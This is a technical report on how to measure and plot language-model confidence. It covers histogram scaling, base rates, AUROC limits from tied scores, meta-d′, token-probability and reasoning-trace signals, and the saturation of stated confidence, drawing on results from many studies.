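If a model is right 90% of the time, a histogram of counts shows the incorrect answers as a row of low bars beneath the correct ones. If the researcher scales both groups to the same area, the incorrect group looks as large as the correct one. Count bars of equal height mean that half the answers at that confidence level are correct, but where the scaled curves cross, accuracy equals the model's overall accuracy, as the density formulas in the previous section imply. A reader who confuses the two plots might think half the answers at the crossing point are right when 90% of them are.

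Bin width can hide a difference between right and wrong answers or create a false one. In the ten-answer example, bins of width 0.1 put all the stated confidence values into one bar, so the two groups look identical. Bins of width 0.05 separate 0.90 from 0.95 and show the difference. In a small sample, much narrower bins would show mostly chance variation.

*Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito et al., 2024) split GPT-4's token probabilities at the median into two bins, "very certain" above and "fairly certain" below, and counted the correct and incorrect answers in each. A median split puts half of the answers in the lower bin, however high their scores are. The paper's histograms did not separate correct from incorrect answers, so readers could not see how the two groups' scores overlapped.

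Smoothing can mislead when scores take only a few values, as stated confidence usually does. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that three values accounted for 78% to 92% of the confidence reports from each of six recent models. A density curve fills the gaps between such values, which suggests that the model often gave scores in between. The curve can also run past the end of the scale, because it spreads each score to both sides and so places half the weight of a score of 1 above 1. Drawing a separate bar for each value avoids both problems.

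Token confidence often has the opposite problem, with many different values squeezed into the top of the scale. For four of the nine models in the medical study, the token confidence threshold that best separates correct from incorrect answers rounds to 100%. For GPT-4o, 79% of correct answers but only 13% of incorrect ones were above it. A linear plot would hide most of this difference, because all scores above 0.995 would fit in half a millimeter of a ten-centimeter axis.

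The usual remedy is to plot the log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), which turns 0.9 into 2.2, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. The ROC curve stays the same, but the shapes of the distributions change. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a flat density on the linear axis and a single hump on the log-odds axis. A hump may therefore reflect the choice of axis more than the model.

### The same curves at two levels of accuracy

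Suppose 80% of a model's correct answers and 30% of its incorrect ones have a confidence above 0.9. Here is what happens to 1,000 answers if the model's accuracy is 90% or 50% and the curves stay fixed:

| | 90% accuracy | 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers above 0.9 | 720 | 400 |
| Wrong answers above 0.9 | 30 | 150 |
| Accuracy above 0.9 | 96% | 73% |
| Right answers below 0.9 | 180 | 100 |
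| Wrong answers below 0.9 | 70 | 350 |
| Accuracy below 0.9 | 72% | 22% |

The scaled plot, the ROC curve and AUROC are the same in both cases, but the practical value of the scores is quite different. AUROC is 0.75 if we know only which side of the line each answer is on. Suppose a system gives out the answers above the line and sends the rest to a person. At 90% accuracy, the answers it gives out are nearly all right, but the person checks 250 answers to find 70 errors. At 50% accuracy, the person finds 350 errors in 450 answers, but more than a quarter of the answers the system gives out are also wrong.

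Calibration also depends on the base rate, the share of answers that are correct. Confidence above 0.9 is reasonable for a set of answers that is 96% correct but far too high for one that is 73% correct. Scaling the correct and incorrect groups to the same area hides the base rate, so it should appear next to any plot that does this.

### A significant difference with almost no discrimination

Papers often report that correct answers had significantly higher mean confidence than incorrect ones. In a large study, this may be true even when confidence discriminates poorly between the two. If 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect answers have scores that follow bell curves with means a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the standard error of the difference in means is 0.02 standard deviations. The difference is then five standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large less than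 once in a million studies. Yet AUROC is only 0.53, and the two curves would look nearly identical. Collecting more answers shrinks the standard error but does not make confidence any better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

In the medical study, GPT-3.5's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval for AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53. But answers above the best confidence cutoff were 61% correct, compared with about 60% of all its answers.

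### The signal-detection approach

Psychologists face a similar problem when they study metacognition, the ability to judge one's own judgments. In a typical experiment, a person decides which of two stimuli appeared and then rates their confidence. Under signal detection theory, each stimulus produces noisy evidence that follows one of two bell curves. The distance between the curves in standard deviations, written d′, measures how well the person can do the task, which is called type-1 performance. Type-2 performance is how well confidence separates the person's right decisions from their wrong ones. The type-2 ROC curve is the ROC curve described above, and the area under it is the AUROC used throughout this report.

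Type-2 AUROC depends on how easy the task is. If an ideal observer sees two stimuli equally often, chooses the more likely one, and bases confidence on the same evidence, then with d′ = 1 it is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.66. With d′ = 2, accuracy is 84% and AUROC is 0.80. The observer makes perfect use of the evidence in both cases, so an AUROC of 0.66 could be the best possible result on a hard task.

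Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the type-2 ROC curve that the researcher measured. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If someone is right 84% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.66, their d′ is 2, their meta-d′ is 1 and their M-ratio is 0.5. Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the available evidence is lost between the decision and the confidence rating.

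Type-2 d′ has a similar name but is a weaker measure. It converts the hit rate and false alarm rate at a single cut into a distance, assuming that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. Fleming and Lau call this assumption highly problematic. If the evidence follows bell curves, the decision boundary cuts off part of each curve, so the confidence distributions are no longer bell-shaped. Type-2 d′ can then change just because someone becomes more confident overall. Park and colleagues used it as their main measure, although their AUROC results pointed the same way.

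Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, applied meta-d′ to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each one answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, which control how random the choice of tokens is, for a total of 224,000 answers. The confidence signal was the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean. The first version of the paper reported these results for 5,000 of the questions at a temperature of 1:

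| Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.85 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.05 | 0.843 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.39 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.752 |

Mistral had the highest AUROC and the lowest M-ratio. Cacioli concluded that it was the best at discriminating but the worst at monitoring itself.

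Meta-d′ assumes a choice between two alternatives, which an open question such as "Who wrote this novel?" does not offer. Rahnev (2025) notes in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* that most measures of metacognition apply only to two-choice tasks. To obtain a d′ anyway, Cacioli treated correct and incorrect answers as the two stimuli and measured how well token confidence separated them. Both d′ and meta-d′ therefore came from the same confidence scores, and neither measured the model's ability to answer the questions. The M-ratios of 0.62 to 0.92 that Dai and Wang report have the same weakness, because both parts of the ratio come from confidence split by correctness.

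The third version of Cacioli's paper drops the M-ratio as undefined for open questions and instead measures how much the confidence score reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. On relabeled answers, this measure differed between models by a factor of almost two and ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC. The second version had reported a link between higher accuracy and less informative confidence, which largely disappeared after the relabeling.

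The third version also tested keeping only the most confident half of the answers. This raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama 3 Base and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. Gemma had the least informative confidence and gained the least, but it still ended up more accurate than Llama 3 Base because it started from a higher base rate.

M-ratios can also be unstable. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, stored at different numerical precision, on the same 3,000 questions. Arts and literature had the lowest M-ratio of four subjects in one copy (0.61) and the highest in the other (1.54), but the subjects' AUROC ranking was the same in both. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, and all the d′ values were below 1; dividing by a small number magnifies any error. In the same study, training doubled the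 gap in mean log-probability between correct and incorrect answers to science questions, but meta-d′ did not improve. A mean gap can grow because the scores spread out, even if they overlap just as much.

Language models can do two-choice tasks, for which meta-d′ is at least well defined. The diagnostic trials in Nazzal were of this kind, but they had so few errors and such a narrow range of confidence that the study treated meta-d′ as exploratory. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) had far more data, including 63,500 judgments of contrast and 14,520 of shape. Confidence computed from the model's raw answer scores predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.958 for contrast and 0.815 for shape. However, these trials varied in difficulty, and the standard analysis assumes that difficulty is roughly constant. Stimulus strength alone had an AUROC of 0.952 for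 contrast and 0.908 for shape, so on the shape task it predicted errors better than the model's confidence did.

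## Token probabilities and what they measure besides correctness

Researchers who use token probabilities to measure a model's confidence treat the probability of an answer's text as an estimate of whether the answer is correct. Correct answers often do have higher probabilities, but an answer's wording, its length and the text before it also affect its probability, and any of these can make a wrong answer more probable than a right one.

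### From one letter to a whole trace

The simplest case is a multiple-choice question that the model answers with a letter. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "B", 0.35 to the other three letters combined, and 0.10 to tokens that are not options, such as "The". The token confidence of B is 0.55, or 0.55 / 0.90 = 0.61 if the researcher counts only the four letters.

Researchers score an answer of several tokens by the product of its token probabilities or by their geometric mean. Many papers report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean and so ranks answers in the reverse order. Mean token entropy also takes into account the tokens the model did not choose. It is the average, over all positions in the answer, of −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The entropy at a position is low when one token has nearly all the probability.

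With reasoning models, researchers can also score the trace, which is the working before the answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a method for this called DeepConf. At each position it takes the k most likely next tokens and computes

c = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)

The score is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. The score doesn't depend on which token the model went on to write, and it can exceed 1, so ECE can't be calculated for it.

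A trace has thousands of these scores, and there are several ways to reduce them to one number:

- Mean confidence averages over the whole trace.
- Tail confidence averages over the last 2,048 tokens.
- Lowest-window confidence averages over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens, and keeps the lowest result.
- Bottom-10% confidence averages the lowest tenth of the windows.

### One answer in several wordings

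Suppose a researcher asks a model which city was the capital of the Ottoman Empire in 1900, and the model's possible answers have these probabilities:

| Answer | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Constantinople | correct | 0.24 |
| Istanbul | correct | 0.20 |
| Istanbul, then called Constantinople | correct | 0.11 |
| Ankara | incorrect | 0.35 |
| All others | incorrect | 0.10 |

The model answers correctly in 55% of samples, yet the wrong answer "Ankara" has a higher probability than any single correct wording. A program that always picks the most likely answer would output "Ankara" with a confidence of 0.35. The correct answer "Constantinople" would score only 0.24.

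The geometric mean doesn't solve this problem, because the ranking then depends on how the software splits words into tokens. If "Constantinople" takes three tokens and the last two are certain once the first is there, its geometric mean is the cube root of 0.24, or 0.62. "Ankara" as a single token stays at 0.35, so "Constantinople", the correct answer, now scores higher. But if "Ankara" also took three tokens, with the last two certain, it would score 0.70 and rank first again.

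A better remedy is to add up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning. The fact-checking system in the first section did this for tokens that express "true" or "false". For open questions, researchers usually sample several answers and group them by meaning. In this example, that would give the correct answer a score of about 0.55. Multiple-choice letters avoid the problem because each option has only one label.

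### Long answers

The product's penalty on length can be large. If each token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of five tokens scores 0.77 and one of twenty tokens scores 0.36. A wrong one-word answer at 0.50 would beat the twenty-token answer. (If the grader also favors short answers, the product will look like a better signal than it is.)

The geometric mean is 0.95 in both cases, but it can hide a single low-probability token. Suppose a sentence has twenty tokens, and the date is one token with a probability of 0.30 while every other token has 0.99. The product is 0.25, but the geometric mean is still 0.93, even though the date is the part most likely to be wrong.

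Correcting for length may not help when answers are short. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on four datasets. Their main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how well a signal ranks wrong answers ahead of right ones for rejection. It is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. When the models answered without written reasoning, their answers averaged between one and four tokens. Across those 16 combinations of model and dataset, the length correction never raised the ratio by more than 0.001 and lowered it by as much as 0.11. One possible reason is that the longer answers in these datasets were also the harder ones, so the product of token probabilities was partly justified in giving them lower scores.

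### Wrong answers that return on every sample

Some wrong answers have a high probability however the researcher computes it, because the model gives them nearly every time. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, a paper from the AAAI-26 conference, separated these from errors that vary. They asked Llama 3 8B each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten times. They then grouped the wrong answers by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups:

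error entropy = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the wrong answers in group k. Dividing by log 10 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the entropy is 0, and the paper calls the model "stably wrong". Ten different wrong answers give an entropy of 1, the extreme of "dispersed wrong". A split of seven and three gives 0.27. Both kinds of error appeared among the questions the model never answered correctly. Where the model was right on some samples, its errors also ranged from one repeated wrong answer to many different ones.

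If a model answers a question wrong in all ten samples, its accuracy is zero whether it repeats the same wrong answer (a stable error) or gives different ones (dispersed errors), but the confidence scores differ. Dispersed errors tend to have low probabilities, so a threshold can catch them. A stable error has both high token confidence and high agreement among repeated answers, so sampling the model again does not expose it.

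Li and colleagues built a confidence target from these entropies and trained models to state it. The target is meant to reflect how strongly the model favors its answer, so it is 0.25 for a question with ten identical wrong answers and 0 for one with ten different wrong answers. As an estimate of correctness this is backward, since all the answers are wrong and the repeated one gets the higher score.

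The same paper compared several signals by AUROC. The answer's average, minimum and maximum token probabilities scored between 0.40 and 0.58 across two models, so they were close to useless. The share of sampled answers that were correct reached about 0.85, but computing it requires the reference answer, so nobody could use it on a new question.

The number of errors that count as stable depends on the sampling settings. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts a model's wrong default answer as a stable error only if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. It drew the samples at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1. The error would count as stable 21% of the time, because that is how often all 15 samples would be wrong.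 A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability to 0.988, and the error would count as stable 83% of the time.

### Written reasoning settles the answer before it is scored

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the token probabilities of the answer depend on that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the gap is 3 inches", the token "3" is almost certain to follow in the answer, whether or not it is correct.

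The probability of an answer a to a question x is an average over all the traces r that the model might write:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

Suppose half of a model's reasoning traces lead to answer A and half to answer B, and each trace makes its own answer 99% likely. The model gives each answer half of the time, but token confidence is 0.99 on every sample. The probability of the final answer doesn't include the uncertainty about which trace the model writes, but agreement among repeated answers reflects it because each sample has a new trace.

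Welch and colleagues tested this by running the same models with and without a prompt to think step by step. These are the rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B, with agreement measured over ten samples:

| Dataset | Product, no reasoning | Product, reasoning | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.525 | 0.264 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.478 |
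| University subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.107 | 0.434 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.345 | 0.684 |

Reasoning made the product of the token probabilities a worse signal of correctness on all four datasets, including the last two, where it made the answers more accurate. A version of the model trained to reason was more accurate still on MathVista, answering 80% of questions correctly, but its token confidence had a rejection ratio of only 0.011, about the same as a random order. Welch and colleagues recommend agreement as a robust alternative, but on the pet breeds agreement also lost half of its value.

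Three further experiments support the explanation that the trace determines the answer. In the first, the researchers took 3,900 OK-VQA answers that appeared word for word in their own traces, blanked out every mention, and scored the same answers again. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning. Blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, blanking the answer raised the ratio only from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. A mathematical trace can determine its answer without stating it, for example by ending on an unevaluated sum, so this result does not refute the explanation, but it leaves most of the loss unexplained.

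The second experiment cut MathVista traces off at successive points and measured the probability of the model's final answer at each one. This probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the final answer was right or wrong.

In the third experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 200 MathVista questions with reasoning, and the researchers then asked it to reason further and answer again several times, with all the earlier text still in the conversation. The log-probability of the first answer was clearly below zero. From the second round on, the log-probability of the answers rose sharply toward zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1. The paper attributes this to the model repeating itself, not to any gain in accuracy. A researcher who asks a model to double-check its answer in the same conversation would therefore learn very little from the new answer's token probabilities.

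Studies of text-only models report similar results. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) found that step-by-step prompting lowered the AUROC of token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Without it, wrong answers tended to get lower probabilities. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning raised confidence most when the model was wrong, whereas Welch and colleagues found similar increases for right and wrong answers. The difference may partly be a ceiling effect, since a right answer's probability can hardly rise if it is already 0.95.

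*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a trace in which gpt-oss-20b expressed more confidence in a wrong answer as it reasoned. The model was trying to recall the year of an award. It first wrote "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of the same year. With more reasoning, wrong answers appeared earlier in the trace and came up more often. In the OK-VQA traces of Welch and colleagues, answers that came up more often also had higher token probabilities, including when they were wrong.

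### Confidence over the whole trace

After a model has reasoned, the probabilities of its answer tokens are a weak indicator of correctness, so confidence across the reasoning trace might be a better one. Fu and colleagues plotted histograms of trace confidence for correct and incorrect traces on 30 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, with 4,096 traces per problem. Correct traces had higher mean confidence, but tail and bottom-10% confidence separated the two groups better. The proposed reason is that averaging over a few thousand confident tokens can hide one passage where the reasoning broke down.

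They tested lowest-window confidence by voting rather than plotting it in this way. For each problem they sampled 512 traces, kept the 10% with the highest confidence, and weighted their votes by confidence. Averaged over 23 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was 83.0% for a plain majority vote over all traces, 83.9% with mean confidence, 84.4% with lowest-window confidence and 84.5% with tail confidence. Selecting traces by confidence in their first 10% lowered accuracy to 81.9%, probably because models begin by restating the problem and planning.

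The differences between the measures are small, and they don't always match the histograms. On HMMT 2025 itself, DeepSeek-8B scored 69.6% with a majority vote, 83.9% with tail confidence and 84.3% with mean confidence. With GPT-OSS-120B, mean confidence lowered accuracy on the same competition from 92.9% to 80.3%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems where the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer.

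Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, drew similar histograms for a much smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) on easier mathematics and science questions. Tail and bottom-10% confidence overlapped substantially between correct and incorrect traces. A small neural network given only the full sequence of scores separated the groups more clearly, so the sequence contains information about correctness that the averages leave out. But the practical gain was small, with voting accuracy on the MATH benchmark rising from 94.7% to 94.9%.

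Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *THINKROUTER* that traces ending in a wrong answer had a smaller share of low-confidence steps than traces ending in a right one, which seems to contradict DeepConf. They counted a step as low-confidence if the most likely next token had a probability below some threshold, and the pattern appeared at most thresholds, especially those between 0.4 and 0.9. If it held generally, discarding the traces with the most low-confidence steps would discard too many correct ones.

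### Whether trace confidence is only length

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested whether lowest-window confidence adds any information beyond trace length, a much simpler signal. Shorter traces are more often correct. Mallappa sampled 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, so that differences in problem difficulty could not affect the result. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting confidence from the logarithm of length and kept only the difference between actual and predicted confidence.

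| Signal | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest-window confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

After controlling for length, lowest-window confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Length matters partly because the lowest point of a fluctuating series tends to fall as the series gets longer, just as the coldest day of a decade is usually colder than the coldest day of a year. Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't remove this effect because the scores drift slowly. If they fluctuated independently, averaging would shrink the fluctuations by a factor of about 45 and nearly eliminate the effect.

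Mallappa tested this within single traces, where neither the problem nor the final answer changes. Lowest-window confidence on MATH500 fell by 0.74 as the part of the trace examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the same scores, which destroys the drift, the drop was only 0.15. In an artificial series with the same drift but otherwise random scores, the drop was 1.10. A long trace can thus get a low score without containing any unusually bad passage.

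Only problems with both right and wrong traces count toward the audit's AUROC, and MATH500 had just 31 of them, so the 95% interval for the length-removed value runs from 0.37 to 0.61. Many traces were also shorter than the window (44% on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K), so their lowest-window score is just the mean over the whole trace. If a model writes more because it keeps running into difficulties, length and low confidence have a common cause, and adjusting for length removes some real information about correctness along with the artifact. Still, the audit shows that choosing among these traces by token count would have worked at least as well as choosing by confidence.

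### Why the trace studies disagree

Differences in model size and problem difficulty probably explain part of the gap between DeepConf's results and those of the two studies with small models. Fu and colleagues used models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, mostly on competition problems that require long traces. Liu and colleagues have some direct evidence that size matters. On ReClor, a test of logical reading, trace confidence was only modestly better than chance with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and much better with a 7-billion-parameter model. Mallappa says the audit does not show that DeepConf fails for large models. None of these studies repeated the length adjustment on the larger models, so the gains on those models could still come partly from a preference for short traces.

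Two more differences could explain the conflict with Xu and colleagues' results. Their models reasoned with Soft Thinking, a method that feeds the model a weighted blend of several likely tokens at each step instead of a single token. Xu and colleagues suggest that blending incompatible continuations adds noise, which can lead the model to a poorly supported conclusion with high confidence. They also measured the share of doubtful steps across the whole trace, whereas lowest-window confidence measures the least confident passage. A wrong trace could contain one long doubtful passage and still have a small share of doubtful steps, particularly because wrong traces were longer in their data.

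Of these explanations, the blended tokens seem the most likely to matter. Mallappa's traces were ordinary text, and the wrong ones contained more words that signal doubt, such as "Wait" (6.7 per thousand tokens on MATH500, against 5.8 in correct traces). Confidence dropped sharply at each such word. But the two studies also differ in model and task, and only a comparison of both kinds of reasoning on the same questions, with the same score, could show whether the blended tokens are the reason.

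Tail confidence can indicate correctness when the probability of the final answer does not, because it scores a different part of the trace. The answer is often one to four tokens long, and the trace has already made those tokens predictable. The 2,048 tokens before it include calculations and changes of direction that the model had not yet settled. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that short windows near the end of a trace were more informative than earlier ones, but that their network did better still with a longer stretch of the ending than with only the last few tokens.

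## Stated confidence and its few high values

When asked how sure it is, a model usually gives a round number near the top of the scale, whether its answer is right or wrong. Many right and wrong answers therefore get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

### Ways of asking

Researchers ask for stated confidence either together with the answer or afterwards. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, told models to answer a trivia question and then give their confidence as a percentage. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) requested it in a separate call after the model had answered. That prompt asked for only an integer from 0 to 100, and defined 0 as almost no chance of being correct, 70 as moderate confidence and 100 as total certainty.

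The wording of a confidence request can lower a model's accuracy on the task. When Cacioli also tried the ten verbal classes that Kumaran and colleagues used, the accuracy of five of the seven models fell from at least 59% to below 5%. One likely reason is that the prompt referred to "the answer above" before the model had given one. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this by asking for confidence in a separate step.

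Models may express less false certainty in words than in numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a test of a model on scenarios where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of them when it had to choose a number, 27% when it could abstain and 14% when it answered in words.

Hedges that models write without being asked are a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in two versions, with and without a key detail. Two raters checked the answers for phrases such as "I think" and "might". The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, which gives an AUROC of only 0.56.

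### How ties limit AUROC

Dai and Wang found that their six models each used between 15 and 28 of the 101 permitted confidence values. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers. Scores from smaller models clustered even more. Cacioli's seven models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, stated a confidence of 95 or more for 92% of their answers on average, and two of them never went below 50. AUROCs for the seven models ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

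The effect of ties is easy to calculate when the most common value is also the highest. Suppose a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the incorrect ones have this value. If we draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, they tie at the top with probability a × b, and AUROC treats each of these ties as a coin flip. An incorrect answer at the top also beats every correct answer below it. Even if all the lower scores ranked perfectly, we would have

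AUROC ≤ 1 − b(1 − a/2)

If 95% of the correct answers and 80% of the incorrect ones share the top confidence value, 76% of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer are tied. AUROC counts each tie as half, and in this case it can't exceed 0.58.

Dai and Wang's results are inconsistent with this limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it gave a confidence of 100, barely more than the 78% for all its answers. With these figures, its AUROC could be at most about 0.6, but the paper reports 0.79. The figures for Qwen3-30B conflict in the same way, so at least some of the numbers must be wrong. The clustering is more believable because other researchers have found it independently.

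### Twelve models on clinical questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models, none newer than 2024. It used 655 questions from medical licensing exams in five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rephrasings of each, for a total of 1,965. For each question, the models chose one of four options and divided 100% of their confidence among the four.

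Mean confidence was 76.1% for correct answers and 74.4% for incorrect ones. (Averaging the values in the paper's table gives 74.4% and 72.8%, nearly the same gap.) Four models were more confident when they were wrong: Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and Llama OpenBio, a medical model. The difference was statistically significant only for Qwen2-7B, whose mean confidence was 76.4% when wrong and 74.5% when right.

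GPT-4o did better, with a mean confidence of 64.4% when correct and 59.0% when incorrect. If its scores were normally distributed with the standard deviations in the paper, its AUROC would be about 0.60. Llama-3-70B had a slightly larger gap of 5.9 points, but its scores were more spread out, so the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.57.

Not all of these older models reported high confidence. GPT-4o was underconfident, answering 74% of the questions correctly with a mean confidence of 63%. Having to divide 100% among four options may have lowered the confidence scores, since any doubt had to be expressed as probability on a specific alternative.

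### Measurements on 2026 models

Newer models sometimes state low confidence when a task is hard. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to name the person who wrote a text, such as a story, a scientific paper or a Reddit comment.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% |
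| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% |

Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.4% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek. These rates are averages over many texts, so they mainly show that most of the models gave suitably low confidence on a difficult task.

Some of the clustering reappears when models do tasks they usually get right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models answer 41 financial questions three times each, using a folder of documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers between 90 and 100, with a mean of 98.5, and got 83% right. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. It was right on 95% of the answers it rated 90 or higher and on 65% of those it rated in the 80s. Its AUROC, calculated only from its four confidence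 bands, is about 0.72. These numbers are rough because there were few questions and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong.

Models can also forecast their success before they try. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its mean forecast for the 87 conjectures in the main analysis was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Almost half of the forecasts were between 50% and 59%, the lowest band the design allowed. AUROC was 0.71, but with nine successes the Hanley and McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.10, so the true value could be anywhere from slightly above chance to excellent.

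Stated confidence can differ much more between models than between one model's right and wrong answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) asked six models to match three short texts to the writers' ages and genders. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with a mean confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with a mean confidence of 88%. For five of the six models, confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Lee chose texts that contradict stereotypes about age, and three texts are too few to show how these models behave in general.

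### Changing the scale

If models mostly use a few of the 101 possible scores, a different scale might give better results. Dai and Wang compared scales from 0–5 to 0–100, converting all scores to a 0–1 range. The 0–20 scale performed best for every model. For GPT-5.2, it lowered ECE from 0.08 to 0.05 and raised the M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.95. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, it lowered ECE from 0.11 to 0.08 and raised the M-ratio from 0.82 to 0.89.

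These gains need confirmation, since they come from the same experiments as the impossible AUROCs and the M-ratio is a doubtful measure here. They are also hard to explain by resolution, because the steps of a 0–20 scale correspond exactly to the multiples of five on a 0–100 scale, which the models already preferred. If the advantage is real, it probably comes from removing habitual answers such as 95 and 100.

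Raising the bottom of the scale made things worse. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all, the models gave scores near the top even for doubtful answers, which should have scored closer to 60. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's confidence scores covered only about 3% of the scale.

Finer scales may be better for models trained to state their confidence. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several confidence formats. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, AUROC was 0.74 with the labels low, medium and high, 0.79 with digits from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities.

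### A ranking that depends on interpolation

Ties also restrict the choice of threshold. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The model used eight distinct confidence values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and left an accuracy of 98.7%, so an operator who needed 98% would have to reject another 16% of the answers.

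An accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. The area under the curve (AUARC) is a common summary. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system rejects everything. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the next real threshold.

If a signal gives every answer the same score and 70% of the answers are correct, its accuracy-rejection curve has only two end points, at accuracies of 0.70 and 1. Linear interpolation between them gives an AUARC of 0.85, because it includes accuracies that no threshold can reach. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.70.

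Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this choice reversed their ranking of methods. These are averages over four datasets:

| Signal | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
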